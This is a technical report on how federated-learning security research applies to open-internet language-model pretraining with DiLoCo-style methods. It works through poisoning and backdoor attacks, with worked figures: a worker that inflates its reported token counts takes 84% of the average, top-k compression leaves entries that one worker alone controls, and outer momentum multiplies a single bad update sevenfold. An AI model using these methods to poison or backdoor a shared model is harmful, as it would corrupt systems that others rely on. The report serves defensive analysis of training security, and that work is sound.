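# Securing open-internet model training: what federated learning research does and does not teach

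## Federated learning and open-internet pretraining: what each protects

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to share. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator, which combines them. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 for mobile phones, and hospitals, banks and government laboratories have since adopted it. Open-internet pretraining follows nearly the same procedure for a different reason. Its participants contribute computing power rather than data, so that people without a large data centre can train a large language model together. In this report, "open run" refers to such an effort.

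Research on the security of federated learning goes back about a decade. How much of it applies to securing an open-internet training run depends on what each setting protects, and against whom.

### Training a neural network on many machines

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. Training begins with random weights. The program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer. For a language model, the right answer is the word that did come next, so it can train on ordinary text that nobody has labeled.

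The program then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. In practice the program takes this step for a batch, a set of examples whose losses it averages. With w for the weights, b for the batch, ℓ for the loss, ∇ℓ for its gradient and η for the step size, one training step is

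w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

Repeating the step with fresh batches is called stochastic gradient descent, and most methods for training neural networks are variants of it. Pretraining is the long first phase of training a language model, when these steps run over a huge body of general text.

Pretraining on one machine would take far too long, and there are two main ways to share the work. In data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own portion of the data. The machines average their gradients at each step so that the copies stay identical. In model parallelism, the machines divide the model between them. The variant that matters most for open runs is pipeline parallelism, where each machine holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next machine.

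Slow connections constrain both federated learning and open-internet pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical household upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, plain data parallelism can train a model of at most about 600 million parameters if each synchronisation must finish within ten minutes. Training a large model takes hundreds of thousands of synchronisations. Federated learning and most open runs avoid this problem by having each machine take many training steps on its own before it communicates.

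### Federated learning, from keyboards to supercomputers

The original motive for federated learning was privacy. A phone keyboard suggests better words if its model has learned from what people type, because chat messages look little like Wikipedia. But what people type includes passwords and private messages. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed leaving the text on the phone and sending the model there instead. *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017) announced that Google was testing the method in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. Gboard had more than a billion installs by 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018).

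The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. A round of it begins when the coordinator, in this case a Google server, selects some of the phones that are idle, plugged in and on free wireless, and sends them the current weights. Each phone runs ordinary gradient descent on its own stored text, for one or more passes. It returns an update: the difference between the weights it ended with and the weights it received. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and selects phones for the next round. ("Worker" is the word used here for any participant that trains. Federated learning papers usually have "client", and papers on open runs "peer" or "node".)

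McMahan and colleagues weight the average by the amount of data. If worker i has nᵢ of the n examples in the round and ends with weights wᵢ, the new shared model for k workers is

w′ = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

The fractions add up to one, so this equals the old weights w plus the weighted average of the updates:

w′ = w + (n₁/n)·(w₁ − w) + (n₂/n)·(w₂ − w) + … + (nₖ/n)·(wₖ − w)

In a run with 20 workers and equal shares of data, each worker's fraction is 1/20. If 19 workers raise a weight by 0.02 and the twentieth leaves it unchanged, the shared weight rises by 0.019.

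FedAvg averages separately trained networks, and it relies on all of them starting each round from one shared model. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of a shared start on two small networks for recognising handwritten digits. The average of the two was far worse than either when they had started from different random weights, but better than both when they had started from the same weights. FedAvg also needs far less communication than ordinary training would in a federated setting. On a standard image task it reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds, while ordinary training took 197,500 steps to reach 86%, and each of those steps would have required a round.

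How quickly FedAvg trains a model depends on how similar the workers' data shares are. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when each share is a random draw from the same pool. A phone's data is not IID, because it reflects one person's habits. In one of the digit experiments, the network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds when workers had random shares, but took 229 rounds when most workers had examples of only two digits. The difference also matters for security, because honest workers with IID data send similar updates, which makes a strange update suspicious. When the data is not IID, a strange update may come from an honest person with unusual habits.

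*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) names two kinds of federated learning, cross-device and cross-silo. Cross-device training draws on a million to ten billion phones or similar devices and uses 50 to 5,000 of them in each round. The devices are unreliable, and a given one may take part only once. Cross-silo training joins about 2 to 100 organisations, whose machines are almost always available and can take part in every round.

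To train one Japanese keyboard model with federated learning, Google ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. In total, 8.5 million phones contributed, each taking part in a little over two rounds on average. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures as the baseline for a replacement system. In the new system, the phone encrypts its training data and uploads it to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a server's processor that can attest to which program it runs. Google still calls this federated learning, but the phones no longer send updates, so most of the attacks and defences that researchers have studied concern the older design. The new system has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters.

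Models trained across institutions are thousands of times larger. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training models at three US nuclear security laboratories, whose classified and proprietary data may not leave the site. The laboratories first tested the system on public scientific papers, using versions of Meta's Llama model with up to 70 billion parameters, then used it on proprietary data. In a separate project, four US supercomputers jointly adapted a 7-billion-parameter model to chemistry, each using data from a different branch of the subject.

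### Four lines of security research

Federated learning leaves the data on participants' machines, but that does not make training safe. The coordinator accepts model updates from machines it does not control, and those updates depend on data that someone wants to keep private. These problems have led to four bodies of research.

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model by sending bad updates or training on bad data. In the imagined run of 20, a hostile worker could send −0.38 for the weight that the other 19 had each raised by 0.02, making the average change zero. Untargeted poisoning makes the whole model worse. A backdoor leaves normal performance intact but adds hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as text containing a certain phrase. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data and lets unmodified software compute the update,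 while in model poisoning the attacker takes over the software and writes the update directly.

The literature also covers Byzantine workers, which may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a detector cannot tell deliberate untargeted poisoning from a fault. The usual defence against both is robust aggregation, a rule for combining updates that limits how far a few bad ones can move the result.

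Gradient leakage is the reconstruction of training data from a model update. McMahan and colleagues noted this possibility in 2016. If a simple model has one weight for every word in the dictionary, and a phone sends the gradient for everything its owner has typed, the nonzero entries reveal which words the owner used, because the gradient is zero for all the others. Larger networks make this information less clear but don't eliminate it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists exposure to a dishonest or compromised server as a weakness of the first federated systems.

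Secure aggregation addresses that weakness with a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the coordinator. Google has used it in production to train models with millions of parameters, with thousands of phones participating in each round.

The last line of research is about stopping free-riders, workers who claim credit for training, or access to the finished model, without doing the work. Researchers have proposed tests of whether an update improves the model, trusted execution environments on the workers' machines, and proof-of-learning, a record of checkpoints and data order that lets others recompute parts of the training. Federated learning for phone keyboards gave little reason to develop such checks, because phone owners aren't paid for their updates.

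### Open runs

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, a large company spreads a run over several of its own data centres. In decentralised training, the computers belong to a community of contributors, and no single owner controls them. Only decentralised runs are open, and they pay contributors or at least give them credit. *SENTINEL* (2026), a study of attacks on runs that split the model between workers, also treats the lack of trust between independent collaborators as the defining feature of decentralised training.

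INTELLECT-1, which had at most 14 workers at a time, admitted only approved workers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a permissionless run, which workers could join without approval if they had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. In place of approval, a validator tested and scored workers' updates before they counted, and a blockchain protocol rewarded contributors. The training text came almost entirely from a public collection of web pages, and each worker received a share that could overlap with others' shares. Workers trained alone for 30 steps between exchanges, much as in DiLoCo, a form of federated averaging for language models. The developers published the trained model for anyone to use.

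The literature is divided on whether open-internet pretraining is a form of federated learning. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey, lists federated learning as one way to pretrain language models on many parties' devices. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), which presents a method for keeping a jointly trained model's weights secret from the people who train it, distinguishes the two sharply. It says that federated learning emphasizes data privacy, whereas an open run has to cope with untrusted participants and may also have to keep its weights secret. Each view is partly right. The arithmetic of averaging is the same whatever the workers' reasons for taking part, but the things worth protecting are different, as the comparison below shows.

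| | Federated learning on phones | Federated learning across institutions | Open run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Each user's own | Each institution's own | Public text that the coordinator assigns |
| Private? | Yes | Yes, by law, contract or classification | Usually not |
| How alike the shares are | Unlike: each follows one person's habits | Often unlike: each follows the institution's specialism | Alike, if the coordinator draws them at random from one pool |
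| Number of workers | A million to ten billion, with 50 to 5,000 in a round | 2 to 100, usually all in every round | Few so far: at most 14 at a time in INTELLECT-1 |
| What one worker contributes | A little private data and idle computing time, in a few rounds | Data that nobody else has, and substantial computing power | Heavy computing power, round after round |
| Main object of distrust | The coordinator, which might read the updates; also hijacked phones | The coordinator and the other institutions, though contracts bind them | The workers, above all where anyone may join |
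| What an attacker gains | Users' private text, or a worse product for a rival company | Confidential records | Rewards without work, or a damaged or backdoored model that others will use |

The two settings differ most in the row on distrust. In federated learning on phones, much of the machinery protects the worker from the coordinator. In an open pretraining run, the worker has no secret text to lose, and the coordinator has to be protected from the worker.

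A finding from federated learning carries over to an open run only if its assumptions still hold there. For example, Shejwalkar and colleagues judged plain averaging to be highly robust in phone-scale training. They assumed that an attacker controls at most one phone in a thousand, because breaking into phones in bulk is expensive. Their finding does not carry over to a permissionless run, even if the averaging formula is the same, because an attacker can join without breaking into anything, and one hostile worker among 20 is 50 times the share they assumed.

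Moving from federated learning to open-internet pretraining can also help the defender. Robust aggregation works less well when honest workers have different data, and an open run can reduce this problem by giving workers shares of the data that are close to IID. Gradient leakage attacks work on updates from an open run just as they do on updates from a phone, but where the training text is public, the attacker recovers only pages that anyone could have downloaded.

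## What a worker sends: DiLoCo as federated averaging

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were both trained with a form of DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents the method as a variant of FedAvg with different optimizers and many more steps between exchanges. These changes determine what a coordinator receives from a worker, and therefore how much of the worker's behaviour the coordinator can check.

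### From FedAvg to DiLoCo

A DiLoCo round starts as a FedAvg round does. Every worker copies the shared weights w and takes a number of inner steps, H, on its own share of the data. FedAvg takes plain gradient steps, while DiLoCo uses AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. For each weight, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

a ← β₁a + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

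Leaving out a correction for the first few steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it then changes the weight by

w ← w − η(a/√v + λw)

Dividing by √v gives all weights steps of similar size, whatever the scale of their gradients. The λ term shrinks each weight slightly. Together, a and v are the worker's inner optimizer state.

After H steps, worker i has weights wᵢ and sends the update

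Δᵢ = w − wᵢ

This is old weights minus new, the reverse of the FedAvg convention used earlier. With the sign reversed, an update points the same way as a gradient, which is why many papers call it a pseudo-gradient. The coordinator averages the k updates:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ)/k

Subtracting Δ from w would give the plain average of the workers' weights, which is FedAvg with equal shares of data. DiLoCo instead passes Δ to a second optimizer, as though it were an ordinary gradient. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, trace this idea to FedOpt, an earlier generalisation of FedAvg from federated learning research. DiLoCo's outer optimizer is gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a decaying sum m of past averages and adds part of it to every outer step:

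m ← βm + Δ

w ← w − α(Δ + βm)

Douillard and colleagues settled on an outer learning rate α of 0.7 and a momentum β of 0.9. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives FedAvg.

Each DiLoCo worker also keeps its own inner optimizer state, a and v, for the whole run, whereas standard FedOpt resets this state every round. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising the state between workers, but this tripled the traffic and brought no significant improvement.

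In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism, with the same amount of data and computation, reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. The outer momentum matters for this result. A later paper, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), reports a loss of 2.76 with it and 2.87 without it on a 512-million-parameter model.

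DiLoCo works best with few workers. When Sarfi and colleagues increased the number of workers from 8 to 32, with total computation fixed and 50 inner steps per round, the loss rose from 2.81 to 2.93. This is a reason to use a few powerful workers in an open run rather than thousands of weak ones. Each worker's update then makes up a large share of the average, 1/20 in the imagined run compared with 1/6,500 in a round of Google's Japanese keyboard training.

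### Compressed updates: SparseLoCo

An update has one number for every weight in the model. At one byte per number, an update to a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 72 gigabytes, which a household connection of 60 megabits per second would need 2 hours and 40 minutes to upload. SparseLoCo, the method that Sarfi and colleagues introduced, sends only a small part of each update. The worker keeps an error buffer e, which holds whatever it has not yet sent. In each round it

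1. shrinks the old buffer slightly and adds the new update: e ← βe + Δᵢ, with β = 0.95;
2. divides the buffer into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picks the k largest in each block, ignoring signs (top-k selection);
3. rounds the chosen numbers to one of four values, so that each takes two bits, and sends them with their positions;
4. subtracts what it sent from the buffer.

The last step makes this a form of error feedback, because a change too small to send now stays in the buffer and can grow. If a weight's update is 0.01 in every round, its buffer entry goes from 0.01 to 0.0195 to 0.0285, and so on until it is large enough for the worker to select. The coordinator averages what arrives, counting unsent entries as zero, and takes an outer step without momentum.

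Sarfi and colleagues tested the method on a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers. At k = 128, or about 3% of the entries, an update was 17 megabytes, compared with 512 for DiLoCo with 8-bit values, and the loss was lower (2.70 versus 2.76). The error buffer seems to serve the same purpose as the outer momentum, since it also carries past updates forward. Adding top-k selection to ordinary DiLoCo while keeping the shared momentum made training much worse. On a live system with an 8-billion-parameter model, each round took 12 seconds of communication and about four and a half minutes of computation.

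### Workers that do not wait: Decoupled DiLoCo

In both methods so far, the coordinator waits for every worker, so one slow machine delays the round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes this wait. It splits the model's weights into 24 fragments and synchronises one at each step, so each fragment is synchronised every 24 steps. Workers keep training while the fragments are in transit.

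The coordinator, which the team calls a syncer, merges a fragment once a minimum number of workers has reported. In most of the experiments that minimum was one. If time allows, the coordinator waits a little longer for others, up to about the length of one training step. Because fast workers process more text between merges, it weights each contribution by

(tokens processed) × (tokens processed / steps taken)

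using counts that the workers report themselves. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A worker that has been away for long copies the weights and the inner optimizer state from another worker before it rejoins.

In a simulation of frequent hardware failures across 1.2 million chips, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training with eight workers, compared with 58% for ordinary data parallelism that could shrink when hardware failed and grow again afterwards. Models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. All of this was on Google's own hardware, where machines may fail but their operator has no reason to falsify what they send. Two-bit values raised the validation loss by 32% here, while four-bit values raised it by 0.09%. Without error feedback, whatever the rounding removes is lost.

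### What the design changes for an attacker and a defender

Only the worker sees the inner steps. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) identified this as the weakness that model poisoning exploits, and studied attackers who usually controlled just one participant. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a hostile worker's update need not come from training. The coordinator training a phone keyboard's model can't rerun a worker's training because it doesn't have the text. The coordinator of an open run can, because it assigned the text, but checking one update in full means repeating hundreds of steps of a large model.

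A checker also needs the worker's private state. Rerunning round 40 exactly requires a and v as they stood at the end of round 39, and those depend on all of the worker's earlier rounds. A worker could invent this state. AdamW divides by √v, so a false v close to zero would make the first few steps enormous even if every later calculation were correct. SparseLoCo adds the error buffer, so a dishonest worker could also blame a strange update on leftovers from previous rounds. Resetting all private state at the start of each round, as FedOpt does with the optimizer state, would let a checker work from public information alone. For SparseLoCo, that would mean giving up error feedback, on which its results depend.

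Updates are also fewer and larger. In the main experiment of Douillard and colleagues, each worker sent 128 updates over 64,000 inner steps. An attacker has fewer chances, but each accepted update carries the effect of 500 steps of training. This mostly helps the defender, because minutes pass between updates, and measuring an update's effect on a sample of text takes far less compute than the training behind it. Lidin and colleagues relied on such tests in Covenant-72B. The defender can also be strict about which updates to accept. When Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded each update with a probability of one half, the final perplexity was only 2.1% worse, even with non-IID data. Those workers were honest and carried on from their own weights, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much rejecting good updates by mistake would harm the model.

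With top-k selection, a hostile worker can send many entries that no honest worker sends. If each of the 19 honest workers sends 3.1% of the entries, together they cover at most 59% of the model in a round. The hostile worker can be the only one to send anything for the remaining 41% or more. Two-bit values do not limit the damage, because the two bits only select from a table of four values that the worker itself computes. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) describes an alternative in which the server chooses the entries for everyone, so Byzantine workers must send the same ones as honest workers. This may make training much worse, since a server that chooses before it has seen the updates cannot pick the largest entries. The closest available measurement is from Sarfi and colleagues, who replaced top-k with random selection at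 the same density and saw the loss rise from 2.70 to 2.98.

Decoupled DiLoCo would need changes before strangers could use it. Suppose the hostile worker in the run of 20 reports ten times as many tokens as it processed, but gives a truthful step count. The weighting formula squares the token count, so the worker's weight becomes 100 against 19 for all the others together, or 84% of the average. FedAvg's weighting by amount of data has a milder form of the same weakness. A coordinator that hands out the data can use its own figures instead of the workers' reports, or weight all workers equally. A hostile worker could also use the recovery procedure to pass corrupted model weights and optimizer state to an honest worker, whose updates would then be bad.

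### One bad update, with and without momentum

Suppose the hostile worker in the run of 20 sends an update s times the normal size, which shifts the average by s/20 of a normal update. Call this one-off error e. In FedAvg the weights move by e, and that is the end of it. In DiLoCo the error also enters the momentum m, and the outer optimizer applies part of it again in every later round. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the weights move by 0.7 × (1 + 0.9)e = 1.33e in the first round, by 0.7 × 0.9²e in the second, by 0.7 × 0.9³e in the third, and so on. The total is

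0.7e × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 0.7e/(1 − 0.9) = 7e

if later updates do not correct it.

| Rounds since the bad update arrived, counting its own | Total movement with momentum 0.9 | Total movement with the same outer learning rate and no momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33e | 0.7e |
| 2 | 1.90e | 0.7e |
| 3 | 2.41e | 0.7e |
| 10 | 4.80e | 0.7e |
| No limit | 7e | 0.7e |

An update ten times the normal size gives e = 0.5, so it eventually moves the model by 3.5 normal updates, compared with 0.5 under FedAvg. Momentum multiplies honest updates by the same factor of seven, so it does not increase the hostile worker's share of the training. The danger is that only 19% of the movement happens in the round when the bad update arrives, so a coordinator that expels the worker immediately afterwards but leaves m unchanged will still apply the other 81%. SparseLoCo has no shared momentum, so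 a one-off error moves the weights once, by αe.

How large e is depends on what it is compared with. If the 19 honest updates were identical, the hostile worker would need an update 19 times the normal size to cancel them. But Decoupled DiLoCo reports that updates from different workers were almost at right angles to one another. The sum of 19 such updates is only √19, or about 4.4, times as long as one of them, so an attacker who knew the others' updates could cancel them with an update of that size. Douillard and colleagues found that updates from IID shares were much more alike than those from non-IID shares, and grew more alike with more inner steps. They measured this after 250 to 1,000 steps, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo synchronises each fragment after 24, which may explain the difference. IID data alone does not guarantee that honest updates will be alike enough to expose a strange one.

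Later updates may correct the error, because honest workers start the next round from the damaged weights and train towards a lower loss. An attacker who stays in the run can work against this correction. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) showed that many earlier attacks were weakened because their malicious updates pointed in different directions from round to round and cancelled out. The paper's own attack keeps to one direction, and it broke the leading defences of the time. With momentum, a constant error e builds up until it moves the weights by 7e in every round, while an error that changes sign each round moves them back and forth by about 1.03e.

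A backdoor is harder for honest training to correct, because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger. Backdoors do fade after the attacker leaves, and the outer learning rate affects how fast. In experiments with FedAvg on small image tasks, *BackFed* (2025) found that a higher rate let a backdoor take hold sooner, while a rate of 0.1 made it last longer after the attack stopped. It recommended 0.4 to 0.6 as a compromise. That recommendation does not transfer to DiLoCo, because DiLoCo combines its outer rate of 0.7 with momentum, which makes it act more like a rate of 7 spread over many rounds.

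### What theory says about local steps

More inner steps could in principle help the defender. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analysed a version of FedAvg in which a robust aggregation rule takes the place of the average. They proved that training brings the model close to a point where the gradient is zero, up to an error that further rounds do not remove. With a good aggregation rule, this error is at most proportional to

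(b/n) × (σ²/H + ζ²)

Here b is the number of Byzantine workers the rule must tolerate among the n in a round, σ² measures the random noise in each gradient, and ζ² measures how much the honest workers' data differs. Noise helps an attacker because a malicious update can pass for a noisy honest one. An update built from H gradients averages much of the noise away. With IID data ζ² is close to zero, so for one Byzantine worker in 20 the bound falls from 0.05σ² with one local step to 0.0001σ² with 500.

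DiLoCo does not meet the conditions for this result. The proof requires the local step size to shrink in proportion to 1/H, so that a worker taking 500 steps moves about as far as it would in one large step. DiLoCo takes 500 full-sized steps because it is designed to cover more ground between exchanges. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on the workers and no outer momentum. In experiments on small image tasks, Allouah and colleagues found that accuracy under the stronger attacks improved as local steps increased from 5 to 35, but they also shrank the step size accordingly. With full-sized steps, Horoi and colleagues note, the workers' models drift further apart as H grows, which makes the average less useful even when every worker is honest. The bound also does not cover backdoors, since a model can have a near-zero gradient on ordinary text and still contain one.

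The other half of the analysis concerns rounds that include only some of the workers. If the coordinator picked one worker at random per round from the run of 20, the chance of avoiding the hostile one for 100 rounds would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and the hostile worker would control the whole step whenever it was picked. Larger samples reduce the risk more slowly than one might expect. Allouah and colleagues calculated that, with 15 hostile workers among 150, a 500-round run needs at least 26 workers per round, and a rule that tolerates 11 hostile ones among them, to be 99% sure that no round exceeds the limit. An open run that uses all its workers in every round avoids the problem. Decoupled DiLoCo brings back a worse form of it when it merges a fragment after a single report, because workers are included in order of arrival and a hostile worker can arrange to be early.

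## Estimating how many workers could be hostile

Most defences against poisoning require whoever runs the training to estimate how many workers could be hostile. Allouah and colleagues call this number b in their error bound. Trimmed mean, a common robust aggregation rule, sorts the workers' values for each weight, discards the m highest and the m lowest, and averages the rest, so its protection weakens once more than m workers are hostile. Setting m too high wastes honest workers' contributions. The estimate therefore comes before every other security decision, but published figures for a realistic hostile share range from 0.01% to more than 10%.

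### The case that researchers overstated poisoning

The lowest figure comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts and Google. Earlier papers on untargeted poisoning had commonly let the attacker control 20% to 50% of the workers. Shejwalkar's group pointed out that controlling 25% of Gboard's workers would mean controlling 250 million phones.

They classified attackers by three properties: whether they poison the data or the model, whether they can see the current shared model, and whether they act once before training or adapt as it goes on. They considered two of the eight combinations realistic. The first is a data poisoner who cannot see the model and plants bad examples once, which they put at no more than 0.1% of phones. The second is a model poisoner who sees the model whenever the server picks one of its phones and adapts each update to it. They put this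 attacker at no more than 0.01% of phones because of the cost. The attacker must buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, or rent or build a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). It must then evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app, when it could use the same access for bank fraud instead.

The experiments simulated phones training on three datasets. FEMNIST has handwritten letters and digits, which the group divided among 34,000 phones. CIFAR10 has small photographs of ten kinds of object (1,000 phones), and Purchase has shopping records (5,000 phones). The server drew 50 phones per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others. With plain averaging and no defence, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

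| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of phones | Model poisoning, 0.01% of phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. The paper's phrase for these results, "highly robust", would be hard to apply to losses of 9 or 10 points.

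The scoring also favours plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Their model poisoner multiplies its update by an enormous factor, such as 10²⁰, which ends all learning as soon as the server picks one of its phones. In the FEMNIST runs, the server should pick one about once in 200 rounds, so the score is roughly the accuracy the model had reached before the first hostile phone took part. This is a fair measure for a coordinator that keeps old checkpoints and can tell which is best, but a poor guide to the model's accuracy at the end of the run.

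The evidence for simple defences is stronger. Norm bounding, which shrinks any update longer than a set length, kept the loss below one point on all three datasets at the shares of hostile phones the group considered realistic. In most settings it did so even when 1% of phones were hostile. When model poisoners controlled 0.1% of phones for 5,000 rounds, the loss stayed under 5 points. Capping the data each phone could contribute was enough to stop most data poisoning.

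For training across institutions, the group simulated 50 organisations and found that data poisoning had no effect, even on plain averaging. The group did not test model poisoning there, considering it impractical because banks and hospitals sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software.

### Fake workers and lasting backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that companies already block Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many participants. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, dropped that assumption. An attacker can run many copies of Android on one computer, which costs far less than hijacking phones. The fake phones hold no user data, and the attack needs none. The attacker chooses a useless model w′, for example one with random weights, and every fake phone sends

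λ(w′ − w)

where w is the current shared model and λ is a large number. Since w′ never changes, the fakes pull in a consistent direction from round to round.

With 1,000 genuine workers, ten fake ones reduced the model's accuracy under plain averaging to that of random guessing. A hundred fakes cut accuracy on Purchase by 32% under trimmed mean, even though the defence was given the exact number of fakes in each round. Random selection gave little protection, as the attack worked about as well when the server drew 1% of workers per round as when it used all of them. Sampling reduces the number of hostile workers in a round, but on average it leaves their proportion unchanged.

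Fake workers do more damage if the attacker knows what honest data looks like. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares attackers who hijack real devices, attackers who invent them, and a hybrid who hijacks a few and uses their data to generate realistic examples for many fakes. It assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the right app and data. On CIFAR10, with 20% of workers hostile and the median in place of the average, 251 fakes costing $251 reduced accuracy to 32.8%. One hijacked device and 249 fakes, costing $250, reduced it to 13.3%. Using only hijacked devices cost $20,000 and reduced it to 10.6%, close to random guessing among ten classes. If good public data exists, the hybrid attacker doesn't need to hijack any devices.

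Shejwalkar and colleagues covered only untargeted poisoning, not backdoors. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that norm bounding greatly limited the backdoor attacks known at the time, but warned that better ones might exist. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), Wen, Geiping and colleagues built a better attack, in which the attacker simulates the next few rounds of honest training on its own data and chooses the update whose backdoor best survives them. In an image task with norm bounding, the attacker sent 100 of the run's 20,000 updates, at random moments in the first quarter of training. The backdoor still worked 60% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% for an earlier method. Median aggregation and some other robust rules stopped this attack.

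Differences between honest workers also help the attacker. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which all hostile workers steer towards one backdoored model while honest workers' updates point in different directions. With 0.5% of workers hostile, the backdoor reached 15% of honest workers' models and succeeded in those models more than 70% of the time. An average over all workers would have hidden this. The more the honest workers' data differed, the fewer hostile workers the attack needed.

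The most recent measurements partly support both sides. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor attacks on a system with 100 workers, of whom 1% to 10% were hostile and ten were drawn at random each round. Attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong under idealised conditions became erratic, especially on tables of records, and some damaged normal accuracy so badly that an operator would notice. Several still worked well on images and text. These tests used plain averaging, which remains the usual choice. Only three of the 14 federated learning platforms the team surveyed listed a defence against poisoning. Published defences also deserve some suspicion. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers on them and identified six recurring flaws in the experiments that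 can create a false sense of security.

### Applying the argument to an open run

Papers that aim to be realistic still choose very different shares of hostile workers. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) allows 5% for data poisoning and 1% for model poisoning, while *BadSampler* (2024) allows 10% for data poisoning.

| Source | Kind of attacker | Hostile share |
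|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Model poisoner on phones | Up to 0.01% |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Data poisoner on phones | Up to 0.1% |
| *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* | Model poisoner | Up to 1% |
| *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* | Data poisoner | Up to 5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Backdoor attacker | 1% to 10% |
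| *BadSampler* | Data poisoner | Up to 10% |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | Owner of hijacked devices | Under 1% |
| Mozaffari and colleagues | Owner of fake devices | Over 10% |
| Imagined open run | One hostile worker among 20 | 5% |

The lowest figures depend on a large population and random sampling. Suppose an attacker controls 0.1% of a million phones, and the server draws 100 phones per round. A round contains 0.1 hostile phones on average, and about 90% of rounds contain none. In the imagined run of 20 workers, one hostile worker makes up 5% of every round. Over 1,000 rounds, the attacker who controls phones supplies about 100 of 100,000 updates, while the attacker in the open run supplies 1,000 of 20,000.

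Sampling also makes it hard for attackers to act together. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 workers in the pool to be 99% certain of having at least four in a round of ten. When every worker takes part in every round, controlling four is enough.

People who join with their own machines avoid the cost of breaking into devices, which was the other main reason for the low estimates. Any of them can be a model poisoner, so the 5% should be compared with 0.01%, which is 500 times smaller. Public training text also helps the attacker, because even a newly created fake worker has the knowledge that Mozaffari and colleagues' hybrid attacker had to steal. If the run pays its workers, the attacker may also earn money while waiting.

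An open run is closer in size to training across institutions, where a few participants all take part in every round. In that setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues relied on contracts to prevent model poisoning and did not test it. None of their experiments includes a model poisoner who is present in every round. According to their account of plain averaging, such an attacker could stop all learning in the first round.

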